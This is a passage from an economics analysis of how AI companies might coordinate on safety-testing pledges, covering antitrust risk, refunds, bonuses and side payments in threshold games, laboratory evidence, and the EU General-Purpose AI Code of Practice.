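A signed pledge carries a legal risk that a company's own policy mostly avoids. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not cover a decision that a company makes alone, even if the company is watching its rivals. Anthropic can therefore announce that it will delay a model when its competitors are careful. If six companies sign a promise to delay together, they have made an agreement, and the minimum participation clause is evidence of it. The plaintiffs who sued four AI companies in September 2026 also distinguished agreements from decisions that a company makes alone.

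Companies cannot rely on good intentions as a defense against antitrust claims. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, holding that this was a question for Congress. Courts are usually more lenient toward common technical standards, so a pledge to use the same tests carries less legal risk than a pledge to release fewer models or release them later. Companies may also jointly ask the government for a law that binds them all, since US courts protect joint petitioning.

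The legal risk changes which clauses can work. Suppose a pledge exposes each signatory to an expected legal cost of 0.3 once it takes effect. In the six-firm example, each signatory would then lose 0.1 under a four-firm pledge but still gain 0.5 under a six-firm pledge. If the risk begins at signing, signatories bear some legal cost even if the pledge fails, so a firm that expects failure will no longer sign in case it succeeds.

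Only Congress could remove this risk completely. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but that would not prevent private lawsuits like the one from September. An exemption would have to be narrow, because a law that let AI companies agree on delays without any outside check could protect them from competition as easily as it protected the public from accidents.

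### Anthropic's hold on new models

Nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. A company that pauses release can still sell its existing models and use new ones internally. Postponing early training is a separate step that goes further, because it delays the next model as well as the sale of the current one. Anthropic did not make either step conditional on what its rivals did.

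The hold, like OpenAI's delay in September, contradicts the strictest form of the free-riding argument, which is that no firm will hold back alone. Williams and Freund had written that it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments that do not depend on its rivals. Those commitments include filters against misuse, so the hold suggests that Anthropic sometimes will pause. It also fits Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without committing to do so in advance.

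Private benefits such as fewer lawsuits and easier recruitment could explain the hold even if Anthropic had no concern for the industry. Anthropic also had reason to avoid a scandal shortly after its stock market listing, and caution may strengthen its case for legislation that would bind its competitors. These benefits go mostly to Anthropic, and none requires rivals to act. Outsiders cannot tell how much each benefit influenced the decision, or whether Anthropic's leaders would have accepted a loss.

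Whether a firm will hold back a model also depends on how long the hold lasts. Suppose that when a firm holds a model until its filters are ready, each of the six firms gains 0.3, the firm itself gains another 0.2, and each week of waiting costs it 0.1. A firm acting alone would gain 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so it would wait up to five weeks. Under a pledge that took effect only if all six waited, each would gain 6 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 2 and would wait up to 20 weeks. A firm would not pause for several years in either case. Assuming that every week costs the same probably overstates how long a lone firm would wait, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old and each month of waiting would cost it more than the last.

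A hold of a few weeks is thus compatible with Anthropic's argument that it cannot pause alone for years. A harder test would come if a rival released a more capable model during the hold. If Anthropic still kept its models back until the filters were ready, private benefits would be a less convincing explanation, because its customers could switch to the more capable model.

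## Refunds and bonuses when too few join

A firm may stay out of a testing pledge because it fears that it will pay for testing and get nothing in return if too few others join, or because it expects enough others to join and prefers to let them pay. Researchers call these motives fear and greed. A refund when too few join removes the fear, but firms still have a reason to let others pay.

Suppose testing is expensive (c = 0.5) in the lawmakers example, where four of six firms must join and each values success at 1.

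| Other firms that join | Profit if the firm joins, no refund | Profit if it joins, with a refund | Profit if it stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The refund changes only the top row, where a firm that joins a failed effort no longer loses money. If four or five others join, the firm still earns more by staying out.

### Fear and greed in the laboratory

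Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tested separate remedies for the fear of losing a contribution and the temptation to free-ride. In their standard game, players lost their contributions if too few of them contributed. One group of players had a money-back guarantee. Another had a "fair share" rule, which required everyone to contribute if the effort succeeded. In three replications, the guarantee worked no better than the standard game, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly.

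Dawes and colleagues had expected this result because people who think a refund will persuade the others to contribute may conclude that the group can succeed without them. Under the fair-share rule, people who expect success also expect to pay, so they gain nothing by holding back. The players' predictions about one another gave this explanation some support, but Dawes and colleagues concluded that differences in motivation were also needed to explain the result.

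Other researchers have found more benefit in refunds. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, point out that contributions in the 1986 experiment rose with the guarantee, though not by a statistically significant amount. They also list studies in which a refund raised contributions. One of these, *Provision of step-level public goods* (Rapoport and Eshed-Levy, 1989), studied the same two motives in 12 groups of five.

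Under a fair-share rule, once four of the six firms had signed, the other two would have to test as well. Combined with a refund, the rule would ensure that signing never left a firm worse off than refusing. But firms cannot impose duties on a rival that has not signed, so a government would have to enforce the rule.

### How much a refund changes the threshold game

Suppose again that each firm joins with the same probability p. With a refund, joining gains a firm 1 − c if exactly k − 1 others join and costs it c if k or more do. If fewer than k − 1 others join, its choice makes no difference. Joining and staying out are equally good when

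P(exactly k−1 others join) × (1 − c) = P(at least k others join) × c

which rearranges to

P(exactly k−1 others join) / P(at least k−1 others join) = c

The numerator is the chance that the firm is pivotal, and the denominator is the chance that the pledge succeeds if the firm joins. The fraction is therefore the chance that the firm is pivotal given that the pledge would succeed with it, and this must equal c. Without a refund, the chance of being pivotal had to equal c across all cases, including those in which the firm would lose its money.

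With n = 6 and k = 4, the condition is

10p³(1−p)² / [10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵] = c

It gives p = 0.81 when c = 0.2 and p = 0.60 when c = 0.5. The chance that at least four firms join, in the best symmetric equilibrium, is:

| Cost c | Without a refund | With a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 22% |

When testing is cheap, a refund hardly matters because firms expect to lose little without one. At c = 0.2 with no refund, a firm that pays sees the effort fail only 5.5 percent of the time, so its expected loss from failure is about 0.01.

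When testing is expensive, the fear of paying for a pledge that fails can be enough to stop every firm from joining. A firm among six is never more than 34.6 percent likely to be pivotal, so without a refund none will risk a cost of 0.5. With a refund, a firm need only consider the cases in which the pledge succeeds if it joins. The less likely the others are to join, the larger the share of those cases in which the firm is pivotal. For any cost below 1, the firms are therefore willing to sign at some probability of joining.

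A pledge can still fail when it offers a refund. A firm that expects nobody else to sign has no reason to sign alone, even though it would lose nothing by doing so. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that every equilibrium in which players make definite choices remains an equilibrium when a refund is added, and that the refund can create new ones. In the example, a pledge with only one or two signatures becomes an equilibrium, because no firm could change its own profit by signing or withdrawing.

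Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, ran a version of this game with groups of ten students. Each student had 10 tokens and could give all or none of them. If at least five students contributed, every player received a reward.

| Reward to each player, in tokens | Successful rounds without a refund | Successful rounds with a refund |
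|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 of 25 and 0 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 20 | 3 of 14 and 2 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| 30 | 1 of 25 and 2 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| 40 | 9 of 25 and 7 of 25 | – |
| 85 | 23 of 25 | – |

Each figure comes from a single group, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern resembles what the theory predicts. In a group of ten that needs five contributors, the chance that one player's contribution decides the outcome is at most 26 percent. Without a refund, risking 10 tokens is therefore worthwhile only if the reward is above about 38. The groups without a refund rarely succeeded at rewards of 30 or less and did much better at 40. With a refund, groups succeeded more often at each of the three lower rewards.

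### When firms can choose how much to offer

Refunds have a stronger effect in theory when people can contribute any amount. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studies a group deciding whether to buy a streetlight. Each person offers some money, and the group buys the light if the offers cover the cost. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back.

Bagnoli and Lipman proved that every equilibrium of this game is efficient if it meets two conditions. No player makes an offer when a different one would never leave them worse off and would sometimes leave them better off, and each player's offer is still a best choice if the others occasionally make small mistakes. The players then buy the light whenever it is worth more to them together than it costs. Their offers add up to exactly the cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. The theorem does not determine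 how they divide the cost.

The shared testing center shows why the refund matters. It costs 3 and is worth 1 to each of six firms. If each firm offers 0.2, the fund is 1.8 short, and no firm would fill that gap alone. With a refund, a firm that raised its offer to 0.8 would pay only if the center went ahead, and would still gain 0.2. If there is a small chance that the others will offer more than expected, the higher offer is more likely to complete the fund. Without a refund, that firm would probably lose 0.8.

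The theorem assumes complete information, meaning everyone knows everyone else's wealth and how much each person values the light. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption. Someone who is unsure what the others will pay may offer less and accept a greater risk of failure. They add that a small amount of uncertainty should do little harm when there is only one project. AI firms probably face more uncertainty than that, since a firm that wants to pay less can keep quiet about how much it would gain from shared testing.

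Laboratory tests supported the theorem for single projects. In *Voluntary Contribution Games*, Bagnoli and McKee (1991) told players the project's cost and one another's incomes and valuations. They concluded that the results were efficient, as predicted. Groups of five contributed exactly the target amount 54 percent of the time.

When a group also has to decide how much of a good to buy, the theory needs several rounds of offers and stronger assumptions about how people reason. In *Voluntary provision of public goods*, Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992) let groups of five buy up to four units, one at a time. They had to buy at least three for the outcome to be efficient. In sessions that reshuffled the groups between periods, they bought a third unit in 38 of 79 attempts. Firms that could build a testing center in stages might similarly fund the first stage and stop.

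Bagnoli and colleagues also describe a refund promise that worked outside the laboratory. In 1985, the New Democratic Party in Manitoba, Canada, asked its larger donors for $250,000 to fight an election and promised to return every contribution if it did not reach the target by a set date. It raised $251,300. One success is weak evidence, because people are more likely to report a campaign that worked.

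Cadsby and Maynes let most of their groups give any amount, and found that refunds helped most when the target was high. They found no clear benefit when the target was 25 tokens. One group without a refund needed 75 of its 100 tokens to earn a reward of 10 each, and gave an average of 15. Two groups with a refund gave averages of 72 and 67, but succeeded in only two and three of 25 rounds, while the group without a refund succeeded in two. With a refund, players kept contributing, but so many tried to give slightly less than their share that the group fell just short.

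List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds in a real campaign to buy computers for a new university research center. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida, asking six sets of 500 households to fund one computer each, and promised three of the sets a refund if the campaign failed. Those households gave $3,017, compared with $2,492 from the others, but the number of donors was almost the same, at 91 and 92. A single gift of $250 accounts for nearly half of the difference. Households without the promise also had less reason to fear a failed campaign than players in a laboratory, because the center would have spent their money on other operating costs.

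Starting a campaign with more money already raised made a much larger difference than refunds did. The two campaigns that began with 10 percent of a computer's price raised $581 between them, while the two that began with 67 percent raised $3,260. If firms behave like these donors, a testing center might gain more from one firm's early public contribution than from offering refunds.

### When too much money comes in

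A refund returns contributions when a group raises less than it needs, while a rebate deals with the excess when it raises more. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) illustrates both with a program run by the Niagara Mohawk Power Company in New York. Customers could pay an extra monthly fee toward a renewable energy project. If too few signed up, the company would return their money, and if more signed up than needed, it could spend the excess on planting trees.

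Marks and Croson compared three rules for handling contributions above the threshold. Groups of five students played 25 rounds, with four groups under each rule. Each player had 55 tokens per round and gained 50 if the group contributed at least 125. If the group fell short, all players got their contributions back.

| What happens to the excess | Average group contribution | Rounds in which the group succeeded | Rounds with exactly 125 |
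|---|---|---|---|
| The group loses it | 124.5 | 63% | 34% |
| Contributors get it back in proportion to what they gave | 124.9 | 59% | 7% |
| It buys more of a similar public good | 138.2 | 69% | 3% |

The differences in success could be due to chance. Players gave more when contributions above the threshold had some benefit, but their groups' totals also varied more, so the extra money did not reliably prevent shortfalls. Players gave an equal share, 25 tokens, about half the time when the group lost any excess, compared with 7 percent of the time when the excess bought more of the good.

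A fund for outside evaluators could follow any of these rules. It would probably attract more money if it spent the excess on more thorough tests. If the firms cared more about splitting the cost equally, Marks and Croson's results support the rule that wastes the excess. However, firms that can talk to each other could agree on equal shares without wasting anything.

### Paying those who signed a failed pledge

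With a refund, a firm that expects a pledge to fail is indifferent between signing and refusing. A refund bonus gives it a reason to sign by paying signatories a little extra if too few others join. *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) traces the idea to the dominant assurance contract, which Alex Tabarrok proposed in 1998 for groups whose members either join or don't. A dominant choice is the best one whatever the others do.

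Suppose that all six firms must sign, that c = 0.5, and that each signatory to a failed pledge receives a bonus of 0.1.

| Other firms that sign | Profit if the firm signs | Profit if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so a firm should sign whatever it expects its rivals to do. If all six firms reason this way, the pledge succeeds and nobody collects the bonus.

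If only four of the six must sign, a firm that expects four others to sign still prefers to stay out, since it would earn 1 instead of 0.5. The bonus b changes the equilibrium condition to

b × P(fewer than k−1 others join) + (1 − c) × P(exactly k−1 others join) = c × P(at least k others join)

With a bonus of b = 0.1, each firm's probability of signing, p, rises from 0.60 to 0.63, and the chance that enough firms sign rises from 55 to 61 percent. The bonus also rules out the equilibrium in which everyone refuses, because a firm that signed alone would earn 0.1.

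When firms choose how much to offer, a larger bonus can make the fund less likely to reach its target. Suppose the testing center costs 3 and is worth only 3.2 to the six firms together. If the fund reaches its target, they gain 0.2 between them. If it falls just short and pays a bonus of 10 percent on what they offered, they gain almost 0.3, so they would prefer the fund to fail. Cason and Zubrickas found in an earlier experiment that groups succeeded less often when the bonus was very high.

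In their 2019 experiment, which resembled an online fundraising site, 120 students played 30 rounds in groups of ten. In each round, they had two minutes to contribute to projects that cost 300, while a screen showed the running total. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each player, who knew only their own value. If a project fell short, players got their money back, plus a bonus of 0, 10 or 20 percent of what they had offered.

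When players could choose between two projects, bonuses raised the success rate from about 30 to 60 percent. Failed projects also missed the target by much more without a bonus, by an average of 90. When there was only one project, 58 percent succeeded without a bonus, and adding a bonus made no clear difference. Seeing the running total may have been enough to help players coordinate on a single project. In the earlier experiment, where players all decided at once, groups of ten succeeded only 20 to 30 percent of the time without a bonus, but the two games also differed in other ways.

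AI firms that could watch signatures accumulate on a single pledge might therefore not need a bonus. A bonus would be more useful if several organizations offered competing pledges and each firm waited to see which one its rivals preferred. This assumes that firms have the same trouble coordinating as students who could not talk to each other.

### Who would pay the bonus

Someone has to promise the bonus money before anyone signs. Cason and Zubrickas suggest that a fundraising site could add a surcharge to the fees of successful campaigns, and calculate that 6 percent could be enough. An outside donor could also put up the money. A surcharge works for a site that runs thousands of campaigns, but AI firms might attempt only one or two testing pledges, so a foundation or government would be a more likely sponsor. If the signatories funded the bonus, they would only be passing money among themselves.

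In the example with four required signatures, the bonus would raise the six firms' combined expected profit from 2.07 to 2.37, while the sponsor would expect to pay about 0.10 per attempt. The bonus is therefore worth more to the firms than it costs the sponsor. But the sponsor could owe a large sum. If testing cost each firm $100 million, a bonus of one-fifth of that cost would be $20 million per signatory, and the sponsor would owe $60 million if exactly three firms signed.

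A bonus might also attract firms that hope the pledge will fail. Suppose all six firms must sign, and testing would cost one of them 1.2, more than the benefit of 1. With a bonus of 0.1, that firm expects to gain by signing if it thinks the chance that all five others will sign is below one in three. If all five do sign, it must either lose 0.2 or break its promise. A small bonus also would not persuade a firm that expected the others to sign and preferred to race. If that firm stayed out, the sponsor would have to pay the five that signed and would get no testing.

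### What a testing pledge can refund

A minimum participation clause lets firms count signatures before anyone hands over a model or delays a release. This matters because a refund cannot give back the weeks a firm spends waiting for test results. Each firm could send a neutral agent a signed promise and a deposit toward the evaluators' fees. If at least four firms signed by a fixed date, the agent would pay the deposits to the evaluators, and each signatory would have to submit its next strong model and wait for the result. If fewer signed, the agent would return the deposits and cancel the promises.

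| Cost to a signatory | What happens if too few sign |
|---|---|
| Deposit toward the evaluators' fees | The firm gets it back |
| Duty to test its next model and wait | The duty lapses |
| Time that staff and lawyers spent on the pledge | The firm loses it |
| Any delay to a release during the negotiations | The firm loses the sales |
| Secrets it disclosed while agreeing on the tests | Others still know them |

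The costs in the last three rows can make a refund useless even if they are fairly small. Suppose that joining still costs 0.5 in total, but that a firm cannot recover some of this if the pledge fails. In the six-firm example with k = 4, the best symmetric equilibrium becomes:

| Part of the 0.5 that a firm cannot recover | Chance that at least four sign |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
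| More than about 0.126 | 0% |

The refund must therefore cover about three-quarters of the cost to have any effect. A bonus equal to the part of the cost that firms can't recover would restore the original 55 percent. Postponing the expensive steps would too, for example by settling the number of signatories before evaluators see any confidential information. These figures assume identical firms that decide without consulting each other.

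The refund protects firms only until the agent has counted the signatures. If exactly four sign and one later releases its model untested, the other three may already have delayed their releases and shown evaluators how their models work. The lawmakers could then pass the strict law anyway. Starting all the tests in the same week would limit these losses, because the others could stop as soon as they learned that one had dropped out.

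## Side payments and benefits reserved for participants

A side payment is money or another benefit given to a firm in return for taking part in a pledge. It rewards participants when the pledge succeeds, whereas a refund bonus rewards signatories when the pledge fails. Side payments could recruit the firms left outside a coalition of four, but the result depends on who pays and how the existing members respond.

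### Paying a fifth firm to join

In the coalition model, with c = 1 and b = 0.3, four of the six firms test because if one left, the other three would stop. Each member earns 0.2 and each outsider 1.2. If a fifth firm joined, its profit would fall by 0.7 to 0.5, but its test would bring the four members 1.2 in total, which is enough to cover its loss. If each of the four pays it 0.2, the fifth firm ends up with 1.3 and the four with 0.3 each, so all five earn 0.1 more than before.

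Once the fifth firm has joined, a member can gain by leaving. The other four carry on testing, and the firm that left receives 1.2, four times what it earned as a member. Dividing the money differently can't solve this, because keeping all five would take 1.2 each, or 6 in total, and the group earns only 2.5.

The larger group is stable if the first four firms commit to staying and testing even when they would gain by leaving. They could then recruit both outsiders with a payment of 0.7 each. The four would each pay 0.35 and keep 0.45, up from the 0.2 they had before. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that members can pay for a larger coalition out of their own gains, but their result depends on this kind of commitment.

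Finus (2004) objects in *Modesty pays* that this result is almost trivial once some countries are assumed to cooperate whatever happens, and that such a commitment doesn't fit the idea of a self-enforcing treaty. Each firm would also rather be recruited than commit first, since in the example a recruit ends up with 1.5 and a committed firm with 0.45. Anthropic did commit alone to admitting outside evaluators, which shows that some firms will go first. Paying competitors to follow would be a much larger step, and paying them to delay a product would add to the antitrust risk.

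A firm with far more at stake than the others may not need committed partners. Suppose one leading firm gains 1.1 from every test, while the other five still gain 0.3. The leader tests its own models, since 1.1 is more than the cost of 1. It can also offer each of the others 0.75 to test, which more than covers their loss of 0.7 and still leaves the leader a gain of 0.35 on every deal. All six firms then test, provided that the leader can enforce the contracts. Feige cites a theoretical study of climate treaties by Fuentes-Albero and Rubio, which likewise found that side payments had the most potential when countries differed in how much damage they faced rather than in what it cost them to act.

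### When an outside sponsor pays

A government or foundation could pay the firms instead. If it pays each participant a fixed subsidy in the original six-firm example, the coalition changes as follows:

| Subsidy to each participant | Firms that test | Combined profit of the six firms | Cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

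With a subsidy of 0.45, a test costs the firm only 0.55. Two firms together gain 0.6 from each test, so a coalition of two is now worthwhile, and the other firms can stay out without making it collapse. The sponsor spends 0.9 and gets two fewer tests than it would have had without the subsidy. Once the subsidy is above 0.7, a test costs the firm less than the 0.3 it gains from its own test. Each firm is then better off joining whatever the others do, so all six join.

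Like the effect of cheaper testing, the dip in the middle of the table comes from the model's assumption that members test exactly when testing benefits them as a group. The dip is therefore not evidence that real subsidies reduce participation.

A minimum participation clause removes this effect because the pledge then fixes the number of signatories required. If a pledge needs four signatures and firms cannot agree on who signs, it takes effect 11 percent of the time without a subsidy. The same subsidy of 0.45 for each signatory to a successful pledge raises that to 85 percent, because a firm that provides the fourth signature then gains 0.65 instead of 0.2, and one whose signature wasn't needed loses 0.25 instead of 0.7. A sponsor unwilling to pay more than 0.7 per firm should therefore want the pledge to state how many firms must join.

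### Side payments in the laboratory

Feige tested side payments in a threshold game with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Each player began with 30 units of money. The group had to contribute 16 units to a project, and contributing one unit cost two of the players 1 unit of money and the other two players 3. If the group fell short, players got their contributions back but each lost 25 units of money.

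The cheapest solution was for the two low-cost players to make all the contributions, which left them with 22 each and the other two with 30 each. The group could also give everyone 24 by having the high-cost players contribute a little, but this wasted 8 units. In half of the groups, high-cost players could pay low-cost players, which let the group use the cheapest solution and still share the money equally, at 26 each. Some groups settled everything in a binding unanimous vote. The others played ten rounds in which each player decided alone, and any side payments came after the group had reached its target.

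| | Groups that reached the target* | Groups that used the cheapest solution* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no side payments | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 24.0 |
| Vote, side payments | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 25.7 |
| Ten rounds, no side payments | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 19.2 |
| Ten rounds, side payments | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 21.6 |

*In the final vote or the tenth round.

Side payments made it cheaper for groups to reach the target but did not clearly make them reach it more often. Over all ten rounds, groups reached the target 87 percent of the time with side payments and 80 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Most groups succeeded even without side payments, so there was little room for improvement.

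Players who decided alone also paid too little to equalize earnings, which under the cheapest solution required about 8.8 units per group in each round. The high-cost players paid about 4 in the ninth round and 2.3 in the tenth, when nobody could punish them for keeping the money. Governments also fall short on transfers. Finus notes that few environmental treaties provide for them, and that those that do, such as the Montreal Protocol, have a large backlog of payments. A firm that tests before it is paid risks not being paid, and depositing the money with a neutral agent beforehand would remove that risk.

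Results from other public goods games are less encouraging. Feige reviews two experiments in which players could reward one another with their own money. In one, rewards had no effect on average earnings, and in the other they raised earnings only when the players had chosen the rule themselves. In a third experiment, the public good harmed a minority of the players, and compensating them did not make them contribute more. This experiment is the closest to the situation of an AI firm that expects to lose from a testing pledge. However, its players received extra money that they could use only for transfers, which may have affected the result.

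The Karlsruhe design fits some kinds of safety work better than others. A firm with excellent biologists could develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge while its rivals paid, because it doesn't matter who writes the test. But every firm's models need to go through it, because extra testing of a careful firm's models can't make up for a careless firm's untested ones.

### Benefits that only participants receive

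Regulators often reward participants with something other than cash. Brau and Carraro (2010), in *The design of voluntary agreements in oligopolistic markets*, cite Britain's climate change agreements, whose signatories received an 80 percent cut in an energy levy. Technical help and shared research can also be rewards.

A reserved benefit with a fixed value works like a subsidy and has the same drawbacks. Reserving a benefit works better when outsiders used to get it for free. Suppose outsiders receive only half the benefit of each test in the six-firm example. With four members, an outsider earns 0.6 and would earn 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. With five members, it earns 0.75 and would earn 0.8 by joining, so it joins. Full participation is now stable, but so is a coalition of four, so an organizer has to get the coalition from four members to six. If outsiders receive only 40 percent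 of the benefit, the fifth firm joins without prompting and the sixth follows.

Brau and Carraro found a similar pattern in a model of competing manufacturers. When part of the benefit is reserved for signatories, usually either every firm signs or none does, and the agreement starts only if it has a minimum participation rule. They contrast this with climate treaties, which usually end up with a partial coalition. A regulator can keep part of the benefit from firms that don't sign, but no such authority exists above countries.

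Much of the value of safety work, such as a lower risk of disaster, can't be reserved for members. Members may also want to reserve too much. Brau and Carraro warn that signatories can gain by limiting the number of participants, and they advise regulators against agreements that let existing members exclude new ones.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union has gone furthest in rewarding AI firms for signing a voluntary code. Its AI Act places legal duties on every provider of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and agents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties, which also bind firms that don't sign. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

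What a signature changes is how the firm proves that it complies. The European Commission (2025) explained the difference in its guidelines for providers:

| | Firm that signs and follows the code | Firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Its own evidence, for instance a comparison of its measures with the code |
| Focus of supervision | Whether the firm keeps to the code | May face more requests for information and for access to its models |
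| Fines | The Commission may count the commitments in the firm's favor | No such provision |

Signatories also received leniency until August 2, 2026. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, a firm that had signed but not yet carried out every commitment would count as acting in good faith. Since that date, the Commission has been able to impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

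In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the 21 are small firms, and the safety chapter matters only for the few that make the most advanced models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of safety.

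Meta refused to sign within days of the code's publication. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Euronews, 2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. If Kaplan is right, signing imposes a real burden, and for Meta the benefit of easier supervision did not outweigh it. Meta did agree to sign a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content, as one of its vice presidents announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026).

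It is hard to tell how much the reserved benefits are worth. In late August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Another set, on safety and security, reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Most such developers in Europe and the United States have signed the code, so signing probably doesn't spare a firm from questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reads the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* as a sign that the office expected firms to have signed the code by then or to be complying with its chapters in some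 other way.

Signatories also sit on a taskforce with the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the office explained that how people use a model after release can feed into the assessment of its risks. The office published its report of the meeting 17 days later, so outsiders soon learned the same thing, but only members have a voice in the discussion.

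The arrangement could become more attractive as more firms sign. If the AI Office has a fixed number of staff and spends less time on each signatory, every new signature leaves more time for the firms that have not signed. Meta would then face closer scrutiny as one of three holdouts than as one of thirty. This pattern would produce a tipping point, but nobody outside the office knows how it divides its time.

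According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory can withdraw at any time. It would then lose the benefits of signing but keep all its legal duties. The United States has no comparable federal law that signing could make easier to comply with. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI firms signed with President Trump. Without such a law, the accord has to attract firms in other ways.

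### Testers, contracts and pooled money

Expert help is one benefit that can be reserved for participants. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A government tester can draw on specialists in weapons and cyberattacks whom a company would struggle to hire, and a firm that learns of a flaw before release can fix it before customers or criminals find it. That benefit goes to the firm alone. It is worth most to firms with few experts of their own and least to the leading labs, whose participation matters most. Testing capacity can also run short. If a tester can examine only three models in a season, a fourth participant makes the others wait.

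Governments could also buy only tested models, or limit the damages a firm owes after an accident if it had completed the tests. If the government's budget is fixed, each firm's expected share of contracts shrinks as more firms qualify, while the limit on damages is worth as much to the sixth firm as to the first. But limiting damages weakens firms' incentive to prevent accidents that the tests would miss, and it leaves victims with less compensation.

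Pooled money is often a public good itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund that October with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers to develop ways of evaluating advanced models. If they publish their methods, firms that gave nothing can use them too. Reserving the results for contributors would give firms a stronger reason to pay, but it would leave the other firms with worse tests, and a disaster at one of them could hurt everybody. One possible compromise is to let contributors see new tests a few months before everyone else and help decide which ones to fund.

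We also can't learn much about free-riding from a sum as small as ten million dollars, because for companies of this size, a good reputation may be worth more than such a contribution.

### The "race to the top"

Customers and employees might reward careful firms without any sponsor. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces then push its rivals to copy it. Recruits are his main example, and he reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the effect is stronger when the careful company is also the leader, but he concedes that this creates a tension, because a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

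Whether such a race reaches every firm depends on what people reward. Suppose that each firm decides on its own whether to test, and that testing costs it 0.7 more than it gains from its own test. In one version, recruits and customers favor the firms that stand out, and the firms that test share a reward of 1.8. In the other, every firm that meets the standard gains 0.9, however many others do.

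| Firms that test, including this one | Its gain if they share 1.8 | Its gain if each receives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The shared reward gives the first firm a stronger incentive to join than the second kind does, but it attracts only two firms, while the second kind attracts all six. Rewards for standing out can still attract every firm if they are large enough. In this example, the total would have to exceed 4.2 so that each firm's one-sixth share exceeds the cost of 0.7.

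Amodei's account of recruitment contains elements of both. A candidate who chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice rewards it for differing from other companies, and that reward disappears once the others copy the practice. Companies that copied it only to stop losing candidates might keep it for as long as dropping it would mean losing them again. The leader then has to find a new practice to stand out. This could produce steady progress, but it favors practices that outsiders can see and rivals can adopt with little sacrifice, such as a published policy rather than a delay of several months.

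Tracking one practice over time would be a better test than Amodei's recollections. If the share of candidates who accept Anthropic's offers rises when Anthropic adopts the practice and falls back after rivals copy it, candidates are rewarding firms for standing out. If every company that adopts the practice continues to attract better candidates than those that don't, candidates are rewarding the practice itself. Only the second result would suggest that the market can hold all six firms to a testing pledge without further help.

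### Paying firms that would have joined anyway

A reward for participants also goes to firms that would have participated anyway. In the subsidy example, a payment of 0.75 to each of six firms costs the sponsor 4.5. Four of them would have tested without the payment, so the sponsor pays 2.25 for each of the two additional tests, more than the 1.8 that a test is worth to all six firms together. The firms benefit from the money, but a government could probably find a better use for it.

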